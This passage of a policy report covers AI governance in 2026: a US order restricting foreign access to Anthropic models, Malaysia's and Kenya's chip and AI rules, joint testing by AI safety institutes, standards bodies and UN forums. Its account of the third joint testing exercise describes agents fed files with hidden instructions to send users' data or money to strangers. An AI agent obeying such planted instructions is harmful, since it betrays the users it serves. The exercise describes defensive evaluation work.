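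### The June 2026 order and its effects abroad

Washington used the same control over access in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released both models that Tuesday, three days before the order. *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (The Business Times, 2026) quoted the order as covering foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". An American company would therefore have had to cut off access for any foreign nationals on its own staff.

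The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place. In early July, Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations.

This is the clearest case so far of an exporter's government using control over a model to get a safety change, which was possible because the model was hosted. Every customer received the safer version of Fable. But Washington put the pressure on an American supplier and gave foreign customers no conditions they could meet to keep the service. A Toronto bank with excellent security lost access along with everyone else. The episode shows that Washington can change which models foreigners use, but it is little evidence of whether Washington can change their behavior.

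The order's legal basis is also uncertain. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown warned that if BIS can require a license for remote access to a model, it could extend its authority to many other cloud services.

Rieger (2026) wrote in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, an article in the Canadian trade press, that the order sent "shockwaves through tech" abroad. The reactions of governments are harder to trace. Two of Reuters's sources described deep worry in Beijing that Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it to do so. Chinese officials were discussing limits on their own models in the same weeks. They seem to have been as concerned about what Mythos could do as about who had lost access to it.

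The two governments regulate opposite forms of delivery. The June order restricted remote use of a hosted model, and in November BIS repealed its general control on exporting closed models' weights. China's draft restricts some transfers of weights but not remote use. A developer could comply with both approaches, so the difference creates little fragmentation. Foreign customers of Chinese hosted services have no protection against a sudden withdrawal either, because Beijing has only chosen not to cover those services in this draft.

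### American open weights and a common test

American companies may release more open weights. Chatham House points to Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 and Mark Zuckerberg's call for lower American barriers to open-source AI, both partly a response to Chinese competition. These releases could spread American models to places that distrust American cloud services, but without enforceable usage policies.

An article in Just Security recommends that the US government work with developers of open and hosted models on a single set of testing standards for both kinds of model, regardless of country of origin. The standards would measure how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks or hidden instructions, whether it contains backdoors, and whether it has an "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". NIST could issue the standards but could not make them binding.

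Most of this list would suit any buyer, but the item on ideology defines trustworthiness by reference to Washington's adversaries, and a government that buys from both countries might reject the whole standard because of it. Testers would also have to decide how to treat safeguards. They should probably test open-weight models with the safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads such a model can remove them. Testing a hosted model that way would overstate the danger to the public, because its safeguards stay in place for as long as the supplier maintains them. Testing both kinds with their safeguards on would make open-weight models look safer than they are.

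## Malaysia and Kenya: buyers that deal with both sides

Malaysia and Kenya both signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026, after years of courting American technology companies. Governments hedge by keeping two rival suppliers interested, so that neither can dictate terms. IFP thinks "swing states" such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to hedge, because most countries want American technology without depending on it. Malaysia and Kenya hedge from very different positions. Malaysia is one of Asia's main sites for AI data centres, while the largest one planned in Kenya has stalled.

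### Malaysia's data centres and the Huawei announcement

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Much of the construction is in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Bernama's *Malaysia Can Strengthen Local Technology* names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies developing AI data centres and cloud regions there, and Oracle has also expanded in the country. Chinese companies came too, partly to rent chips that American rules stopped them from importing.

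In May 2025 Malaysia briefly seemed to be adding a Chinese stack. The deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced on 19 May that a national AI project would use 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware, with a DeepSeek model. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, treated this as proof that China was already exporting a full stack. The next day Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. The trade ministry then described the project as a private venture that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

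BIS had warned a week earlier that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law. American pressure is therefore the most likely explanation for the retreat, though no Malaysian official confirmed it. Malaysia was also waiting to learn how many Nvidia chips it could buy, because BIS had just dropped the Diffusion Rule and promised a replacement.

### Permits for chip exports

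US officials also worried that American chips were passing through Malaysia to China. In March 2025 Singapore's law minister said that servers with Nvidia chips sent to Malaysia might have had a different final destination. By July, the US Commerce Department reportedly planned to block such shipments (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*, 2025). On 14 July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country.

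The requirement is part of Malaysian law but uses American definitions. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) traces it to the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets officials restrict goods that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that officials took the list of chips largely from BIS's rules. They kept the American threshold, so a chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside the main category if its maker did not design or market it for data centres.

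W.Media's *Malaysia imposes curbs on exports of US-origin AI chips* reports that some observers saw the permits as a concession in tariff talks. Malaysia had until 1 August to avoid a 25% American tariff on some of its exports. The permits remained after that deadline, and in July 2026 Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization that they were still in force, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

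Malaysia had adopted the American rule against smuggling but kept its chip rental business. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Johor without a permit because the chips never left the country.

### The October 2025 trade agreement

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It covers goods from cheese to nuclear fuel, but several articles would affect how Malaysia deals with Chinese technology. The table compares the signed text, from The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), with the explanation Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) gave the public in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

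| Subject | What Malaysia agreed to | MITI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Article 5.2) | Align with every unilateral American export control and stop Malaysian companies from undermining them | Cooperation, subject to Malaysian law |
| American import bans and duties on security grounds (Article 5.1) | Adopt a measure with equivalent effect, or agree a timetable for one | Applies only to shared interests, after discussion |
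| New digital trade agreements (Article 3.3) | Consult Washington first if the agreement would jeopardise essential American interests | No American veto |
| New free trade agreements (Article 5.3) | Accept that Washington may end the deal and restore tariffs if consultations fail | A last resort |

MITI is right that Washington gets no formal veto and that Malaysia would act through its own legal process. But Malaysia promised to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", which is a much stronger commitment than cooperation. Article 5.1 could also apply directly to AI. If Washington banned a Chinese AI service on security grounds, it could ask Malaysia for an equally restrictive measure, and the two governments would have to argue about whether they shared the concern. In *Malaysia’s Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, Yin Shao Loong (2025) of the Khazanah Research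 Institute, a Malaysian think tank, was much more concerned than MITI, arguing that the deal binds Malaysia to American standards and obligations on security, at some risk to its freedom to make policy.

Another article of the agreement could limit a Malaysian safety law. It bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Regulators can still demand source code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or inspection, and the ban does not cover government procurement. A Malaysian regulator could therefore examine an American model after an accident, and a ministry could ask for access to a model it was buying. A general rule that developers must submit their model weights for testing before launch would probably conflict with the agreement.

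Malaysia signed the deal mainly because of tariffs. MITI pointed out that the United States was the country's largest export market, taking goods worth RM198.65 billion in 2024, and that without a deal those goods would face a tariff of 24% or more. Under the deal, the rate was 19%. The deal also offered a possible technological benefit, since Washington may take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers US export controls.

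### Whether the agreement still stands

It is unclear whether the agreement will take effect. It would do so 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, but Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* reports that, after a strong domestic backlash, Malaysia did not ratify it. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister who negotiated the deal, acknowledged before leaving office that it was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*.

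On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law behind Trump's reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" on 16 March, but appeared to retreat the next day. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) noted that neither side had given written notice to end it. The economist Tham Siew Yean argued in Fulcrum that the security articles had never depended on the tariff law and arguably remained intact.

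In November, both governments were still citing each other's promises under the agreement. On the 25th, the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, and was considering up to 25% if the talks or Malaysia's commitments proved unsatisfactory. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports Johari's reply that Malaysia would hold Washington to the 19% ceiling. Washington will fix the final rate in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the threat of higher tariffs gives Malaysia a reason to keep its promise on export controls, even if that promise has no legal force.

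### The November 2026 chip rule in Malaysia

The remote-access rule closed the gap left by Malaysia's permits, because it covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A lot of investment in Malaysia depends on how BIS applies the rule. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, which was 35.2% of all approved investment. Across all industries, American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of approved investment and Chinese companies for about RM38 billion. The country had 117 approved data centre projects, 55 of them operating.

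Johari accepted the rule within two days of its publication for inspection. He told Reuters that data centres should comply because chips were strategic assets, and that the rule would give investors "clear direction". He had already said on 12 November that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported. He also defended the industry, saying Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips and could not "simply accuse" them.

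A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Malaysia's investment agency agreed to tell every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve any of them. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, describes this as advice, though MITI promised action against anyone who broke the law. The measure closely matches Malaysia's commitment in the unratified agreement to cooperate in restricting dealings with companies on that list.

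Malaysia is therefore strong evidence that the United States has leverage over chip diversion. It changed its law and then its advice to industry, each time after Washington had threatened or imposed restrictions. But it got little in return. After 16 months of chip permits and a signed promise to follow American controls, Malaysia was still among the five countries that BIS considered unusually risky. Another government might conclude that cooperation brings less than the UAE got for its money and its help in a war.

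### Malaysia's AI Governance Bill

Malaysia's rules for AI itself have other origins. The first regional reference was the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the group's ten members endorsed in February 2024. It is voluntary, mainly addresses companies, and borrows heavily from a framework Singapore had written for its own businesses. That September, Malaysia published voluntary national guidelines with seven principles. Six of them, from fairness to accountability, nearly match Microsoft's six principles for responsible AI. The seventh is the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. Such lists were common by then, so the resemblance does not prove that Malaysia copied Microsoft's.

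Malaysia is now preparing a binding law. The National AI Office published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill on 10 July 2026, six days before Malaysia signed up to WAICO. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would cover AI systems throughout their life cycle, including those built into other products and those that people use remotely. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the bill would combine a central AI authority with existing industry regulators, set national principles, and scale legal duties to each system's risk.

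Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* says that developers and the organisations that deploy AI would have separate duties, which could overlap. The Sun's *Malaysia's AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026) reports that developers would have a legal duty to manage risks and prevent harm. KPMG's *From capacity to capability* (2026) expected the bill to require harm assessments and incident reports as well.

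This looks most like the EU's AI Act in outline, which also sorts systems by risk and separates those who develop them from those who use them. The resemblance is partly deliberate, since MyDIGITAL asked for international comparisons and advice on risk-based regulation in its *Request for Proposal (RFP)*, the official tender for help with drafting. Malaysia relies on international standards bodies for technical detail, and a government website gives companies access to more than 80 of their AI standards.

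Anwar has stressed that Malaysia's approach differs from Europe's. He told parliament that Malaysia would pay special attention to citizens' rights and to moral and ethical questions, which he thought Western rules neglected, according to Newswav's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability*. That could lead to stronger protection for users, but Malaysia already censors its broadcasters, and it could also set rules on what AI models may say. Such rules would come from Malaysian politics, much as Basu found that internet controls in India and Indonesia came from domestic politics.

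The bill's weak point is enforcement. It would apply to any AI system used in Malaysia, wherever the supplier hosts it, but foreign companies obey the EU's rules because they need its market. CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* expresses doubt that Malaysia has the same leverage over foreign developers, and cites a Malaysian law firm's proposal to fill the gap through international cooperation. If the American or Chinese government wanted AI safety rules to spread, it could help by requiring its companies to answer Malaysian regulators, but neither has offered to do so.

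The bill would still come closer to a safety standard than anything in the trade agreement or the chip rules. In July, the drafters had not settled the details that determine whether it covers severe dangers, such as a model that can plan cyberattacks.

### Kenya's American project and Chinese networks

Kenya received a major American offer in May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company that had recently promised the US government it would drop its Chinese suppliers, announced a $1 billion package. G42 and its partners would build a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria in the Rift Valley, and Microsoft would use it to provide cloud services to East Africa. The data centre would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to one gigawatt. The package also included training and an AI model in Swahili and English.

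This is the stalled project that IFP cited as a warning against building ahead of local demand. Electricity supply was also a problem. Kenya's peak demand in 2025 was only about 2.3 gigawatts, and the full-sized data centre would have needed the equivalent of more than two-fifths of that.

Chinese companies had already built much of Kenya's digital infrastructure. Huawei worked on the national fibre-optic network, which Chinese state loans helped to finance, and supplied police in Nairobi and Mombasa with a camera and communications system. In April 2019 Kenya signed a contract with Huawei, worth about $170 million, for a government data centre and "smart city" systems at Konza, a new technology city south of Nairobi.

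### Kenya's AI rules

In 2019, seven months after the Konza contract, Kenya passed a Data Protection Act that closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The act created an independent data commissioner and gave people some protection against decisions made entirely by machines. This suggests that Chinese infrastructure was not the main influence on Kenyan law.

Kenyan authorities have since used their own law against an American-backed technology company. In August 2023 the government suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which scanned people's eyes in return for cryptocurrency. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. Kenya is a small market, but enforcement was easier because Worldcoin needed to have its scanners and staff in the country. It would be harder to enforce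 the law against a developer that only offers a chatbot over the internet.

Kenya published a National AI Strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025, with support from the German development agency GIZ. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, and governance is one of several supporting themes. Its aim of bringing more computing power, data and models under Kenyan control would suit Beijing's language about sovereignty, but it also reflects an African policy that is older than WAICO. In July 2024 the African Union adopted a non-binding Continental AI Strategy, which urges governments to write national strategies, build up local skills and data, and guard against harm.

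Kenya has joined institutions on both the American and Chinese sides. In November 2024 it was a founding member, and the only African one, of the international network of AI safety institutes that the American government convened in San Francisco. Twenty months later it signed the WAICO agreement.

### Where the rules came from

| Country | Rule or commitment | Force | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
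| Malaysia | ASEAN guide, 2024 | Voluntary | Regional, after Singapore |
| Malaysia | National AI guidelines, 2024 | Voluntary | Home-grown, with common international principles |
| Malaysia | Chip export permits, 2025 | Binding | American |
| Malaysia | Export-control articles of the trade agreement, 2025 | Signed, not ratified | American |
| Malaysia | AI Governance Bill, 2026 | Proposed | European in outline, with home-grown aims |
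| Malaysia | Advice to shut out seven companies, 2026 | Advisory | American |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019 | Binding | European |
| Kenya | African Union strategy, 2024 | Voluntary | Regional |
| Kenya | National AI Strategy, 2025 | Government policy | Home-grown, with European help |
| Both | WAICO agreement, 2026 | Signed | Chinese |

The technology each country bought predicted its rules on where chips may go. Malaysia needed American chips and adopted American rules about where they may go, while Kenya had few such chips to lose and did not adopt a comparable rule. The supplier's nationality predicted very little about rules on how people should build and use AI. Malaysia depends on American hardware but is drafting a law that resembles Europe's, and Kenya bought Chinese networks but passed a European-style data law. Two countries cannot establish a general pattern, and both had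 reasons unrelated to AI to look to Europe, including trade and, in Kenya, development aid.

WAICO is the only Chinese entry in the table, and it requires little of its members. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards in practice. Most of the rules in the table predate WAICO, so they cannot show which will happen. A better test will be whether Malaysia's final bill refers to a standard or certificate that WAICO has recommended.

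### Hedging and dependence

Officials in both countries give practical reasons for dealing with both sides. Ruto has said that Kenya is facing forward, towards opportunities, rather than east or west. The state news agency Bernama reported that Tengku Zafrul, then Malaysia's trade minister, wanted companies there to have "open and comprehensive access to international AI chips" while the country built up its own abilities. MITI insisted that the trade agreement did not change Malaysia's policy of neutrality.

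The objection is that hedging gets harder as a country depends more on one supplier. IFP recommends American-run cloud services partly for this reason. Customers pay for them continually and build their own systems on top, which makes it hard for a Chinese competitor to win their business later. A country that buys only the hardware can still run Chinese software on it. The November rule pushes Malaysia towards American-run cloud services by exempting American-owned data centres.

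Malaysia is in difficulty because it came to depend on both sides at once. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia and to hit Malaysia especially hard (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). One industry source told Mustaffa that up to half of the data centre capacity reserved in the region might never be built. A property consultant in Johor said that investors had not pulled out, but that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. Data centres that mostly serve social media and online shops should be less affected, because BIS exempted recommendation systems.

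So far the pressure has targeted chips and Chinese tenants. A Malaysian hospital can still run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, and Malaysia can still belong to WAICO. Tham advises Malaysia to sell more to other countries so that American tariffs hurt less, but new export markets would not replace Nvidia's chips. Kenya is freer to turn down American conditions, mainly because it has so little American AI hardware to lose. Because of that same lack of hardware, its companies and researchers have to rent computing power abroad.

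## Shared testing, standards and United Nations bodies

If officials in Malaysia or Kenya want to check a foreign model for dangerous abilities, they need a test whose results the developer and other governments will accept. Safety rules can fragment only where countries share such tests or were close to sharing them. By December 2026 governments had agreed on much of the vocabulary and some of the methods for testing AI, but not on any test result that should stop a developer from releasing a model.

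### The network of AI safety institutes

The most serious attempt at common testing began on 21 November 2024, when ten government bodies that study AI risks met in San Francisco. They came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their new International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised in its mission statement to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to reduce the harm.

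China did not help found the network and has not joined since. It had no single national institute to send in 2024, although several Chinese research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart in February 2025. The American and British institutes could still test Kimi K3, but Chinese testers have no say in the network's methods, which gives Beijing an easy reason to reject results it dislikes.

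The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran three joint tests in its first year. In the first, a small pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three public benchmarks, one of them in school mathematics. The network wanted to compare testing methods more than to learn about the model. The main lesson was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Two honest laboratories could therefore disagree about the same model, so a government that accepted a foreign certificate would need to know how the laboratory had run the test.

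The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). That account names nine participants and leaves out the United States, as do the reports on the third exercise. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* puts the number of countries at ten, so the United States may have taken some part.

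The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Testers gave agents built on two models, one closed and one open-weight, tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The tools were simulated. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and native speakers checked the results in nine languages.

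The agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the closed model passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language and the open-weight model about 35%. The highest pass rates in the earlier exercise, on ordinary conversation, were around 99%. The two exercises are only roughly comparable because they tested different models and subjects. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or mishandling its tools, so the pass rates measure competence as well as safety.

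The testers also asked two other models to grade the agents. These automated judges disagreed with human graders in 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. In a separate set of hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were. A ministry that relied on automated testing could therefore approve a dangerous agent. It could not use this exercise to choose a supplier, because the network did not name the models.

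### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a response to the pace of AI development and stresses that wider use of AI depends on public trust. The United States had already renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025.

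The American government gives the network a more competitive purpose. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China seems unlikely to join on those terms. The United States has remained active in the group while rejecting most other international work on AI governance. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed its own draft guidance.

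The members' technical work changed less than the name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, they agreed that testers should decide what they want to learn before they start and describe their methods so that others can repeat the test. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. A safety standard would need one, because without it a regulator cannot tell which scores should cause concern.

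Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, as they completed their first guide to best practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for independent testers who use existing benchmarks and grade the answers automatically. It covers choosing a benchmark, writing the code, running the test and finding errors. It recommends grading every model by the same rules, though testers may adapt the prompts to each model to find out the most it can do. It also recommends comparing a sample of the automated grades with human ones.

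The guide leaves out many of the tests that matter most for serious harm, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, and experiments on whether a model helps people do things they could not do with an internet search. It also does not explain how to interpret results. A laboratory that followed it could measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but not whether the public version would refuse to answer them or whether the answers would help a novice make a weapon.

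The guide's most important source was NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, so American testing methods have spread through it without any chip sale or export condition. The guide is public, so a Malaysian or Chinese laboratory can use it too. It might also gain some legal weight in Europe, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

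UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will focus next on agents. It also describes a Canadian proposal that testers disclose their aims and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons or new ways around safeguards. The same approach might help governments exchange information about threats, which China's Action Plan calls for.

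### The ISO and IEC committee on AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write voluntary standards, set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. The American and Chinese standards bodies each have one vote as participating members, so experts from the two countries comment and vote on the same drafts.

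Both governments' stated policies favour staying in international standards bodies. China's Action Plan backs the ISO and IEC by name. America's AI Action Plan objects to Chinese influence in international bodies, but it calls on American officials to argue for their own approach inside them. Industry experts do most of the committee's work, which may also protect it from some of the disputes between the governments.

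The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It covers who in an organisation is responsible for AI, how the organisation assesses risks, what records it keeps and how it corrects mistakes. An auditor can certify an American or a Chinese company against the same text. But the certificate shows only that the company has a process for managing risk. Two certified companies can accept different risks, and the standard does not list abilities that a model must not have.

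Different sets of rules can use the same word to mean different things. At a United Nations meeting in July 2026, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said that "transparency" in ISO standards means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means that the company can supply logs and other evidence (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*, automatic transcript). Infosys had tried to use AI to match the two sets of requirements and found it much harder than expected. The difference raises costs, but the rules do not conflict, because a company can both keep logs and explain its model. The difference is also unrelated to whether a customer buys from the United States or China.

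Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, gave a more encouraging example at the same session. Japan and Singapore had compared a framework from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations with the Hiroshima AI Process and found far more similarities than gaps. Under the Hiroshima process, the G7 group of rich democracies wrote a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023. The overlap should make it easier for developers to work in both regions, though neither framework is binding. The G7 updated its system for companies to report on the code in May 2026, but Brookings notes that the leaders' statements a month later did not mention the process.

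American and Chinese standards are most likely to split over AI agents. Experts at a Brookings discussion in July thought that the two countries might develop separate standards for them. CAISI has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models at an International Telecommunication Union summit in Geneva. The Chinese initiative covers foundation models in general, so the two do not yet compete directly. If the two countries developed incompatible ways for agents to identify themselves and show what they are authorised to do, a bank using American agents could struggle to deal with a supplier using Chinese ones.

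### The Delhi summit

Governments have also held a series of AI summits since 2023. The first, in Britain, focused on severe risks, but by the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, the main subject was how to spread the benefits of AI. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations signed the closing declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

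The signatories agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the foundation of public trust, but they made no concrete commitments. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a late draft in which the negotiators carefully avoided them. The draft's security section recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a "voluntary and non-binding" collection of testing tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. A small country could find those tools useful, but it would have no right to demand that a supplier pass any of the tests.

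The United States had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US signature in Delhi may show some openness to cooperation as long as the commitments are voluntary. That is plausible, but the Delhi declaration was weak enough for almost any government to sign.

The American delegation came to the summit mainly to sell American AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in his speech, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance should be local, and that countries could gain "real AI sovereignty" by adopting the best available technology while their own companies developed (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He offered the American AI Exports Program as the way to do this.

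Kratsios also announced new help for buyers. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, and a new World Bank fund would join the federal lenders in supporting AI projects. The Peace Corps would send technically trained volunteers to help developing countries use American systems in public services such as schools and hospitals. None of these offers came with a safety condition. Kratsios argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy.

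Other American officials put less weight on the buyer's independence. According to Basu, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in Delhi, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." Kratsios had said of American-built infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." Four months later, Anthropic's foreign customers found that this promise did not cover hosted models.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

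On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess existing research and publish a report each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners to compare policies.

Washington did not block consensus in August but soon turned against both bodies. It objected at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch in September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The vote was 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence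 Panel*, and only Paraguay sided with the United States. Close American partners Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement that welcomed the panel. Reliance on American technology evidently did not oblige them to vote with Washington.

China, whose Action Plan backed both bodies, wants them to concentrate on capacity building. It told the General Assembly that the panel should treat this as a "core issue". At the Dialogue in Geneva in July, Ambassador Jia Guide added that countries have a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He was partly responding to American pressure over Chinese suppliers. The right he described commits China to very little, because it does not include a right to inspect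 the products.

Every member state could attend the Geneva meeting, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. So governments' own priorities explain part of the neglect of safety at the UN, and China's emphasis on development suits many governments.

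The panel warned in a preliminary report that the length of software tasks that agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This restraint may help the panel keep the trust of rival governments, but somebody else has to turn its findings into a standard.

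Costa Rica made the most practical proposal in Geneva. Its representative, who co-chaired the session on safety, said the world needs a common way to prove that developers follow the principles they have already accepted. Before the next Dialogue, countries would work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests in many languages. Later they could recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates. Countries could keep their own laws and adopt these measures at different speeds.

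The meeting did not adopt the plan. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs' summary listed four areas of emerging agreement: AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects; countries have very unequal access to it; governments should protect human rights, especially those of children; and nobody can govern AI alone. The fourth point includes support for "interoperable approaches", which leaves room for Costa Rica's idea. The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the General Assembly had authorised only that one further meeting.

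American officials leave some room for cooperation outside the UN. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg of the State Department said Washington was discussing joint work with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Washington had not yet decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

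### Promises between leaders

The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that he gave no details, and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". As reported, these statements would not require other countries to do anything.

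Britain has proposed asking more of them. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China as well as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so an agreement there would cover several countries that buy from both exporters. The compact is still only a proposal, and governments would have to decide who carries out the checks.

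### Rival, weak and missing standards

| Subject | What existed by December 2026 | State of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Political content of models' answers | Chinese content rules; American tests that count agreement with Chinese party positions as a fault | Rival |
| General principles | Delhi declaration | Shared but weak |
| How companies manage risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | Shared but weak |
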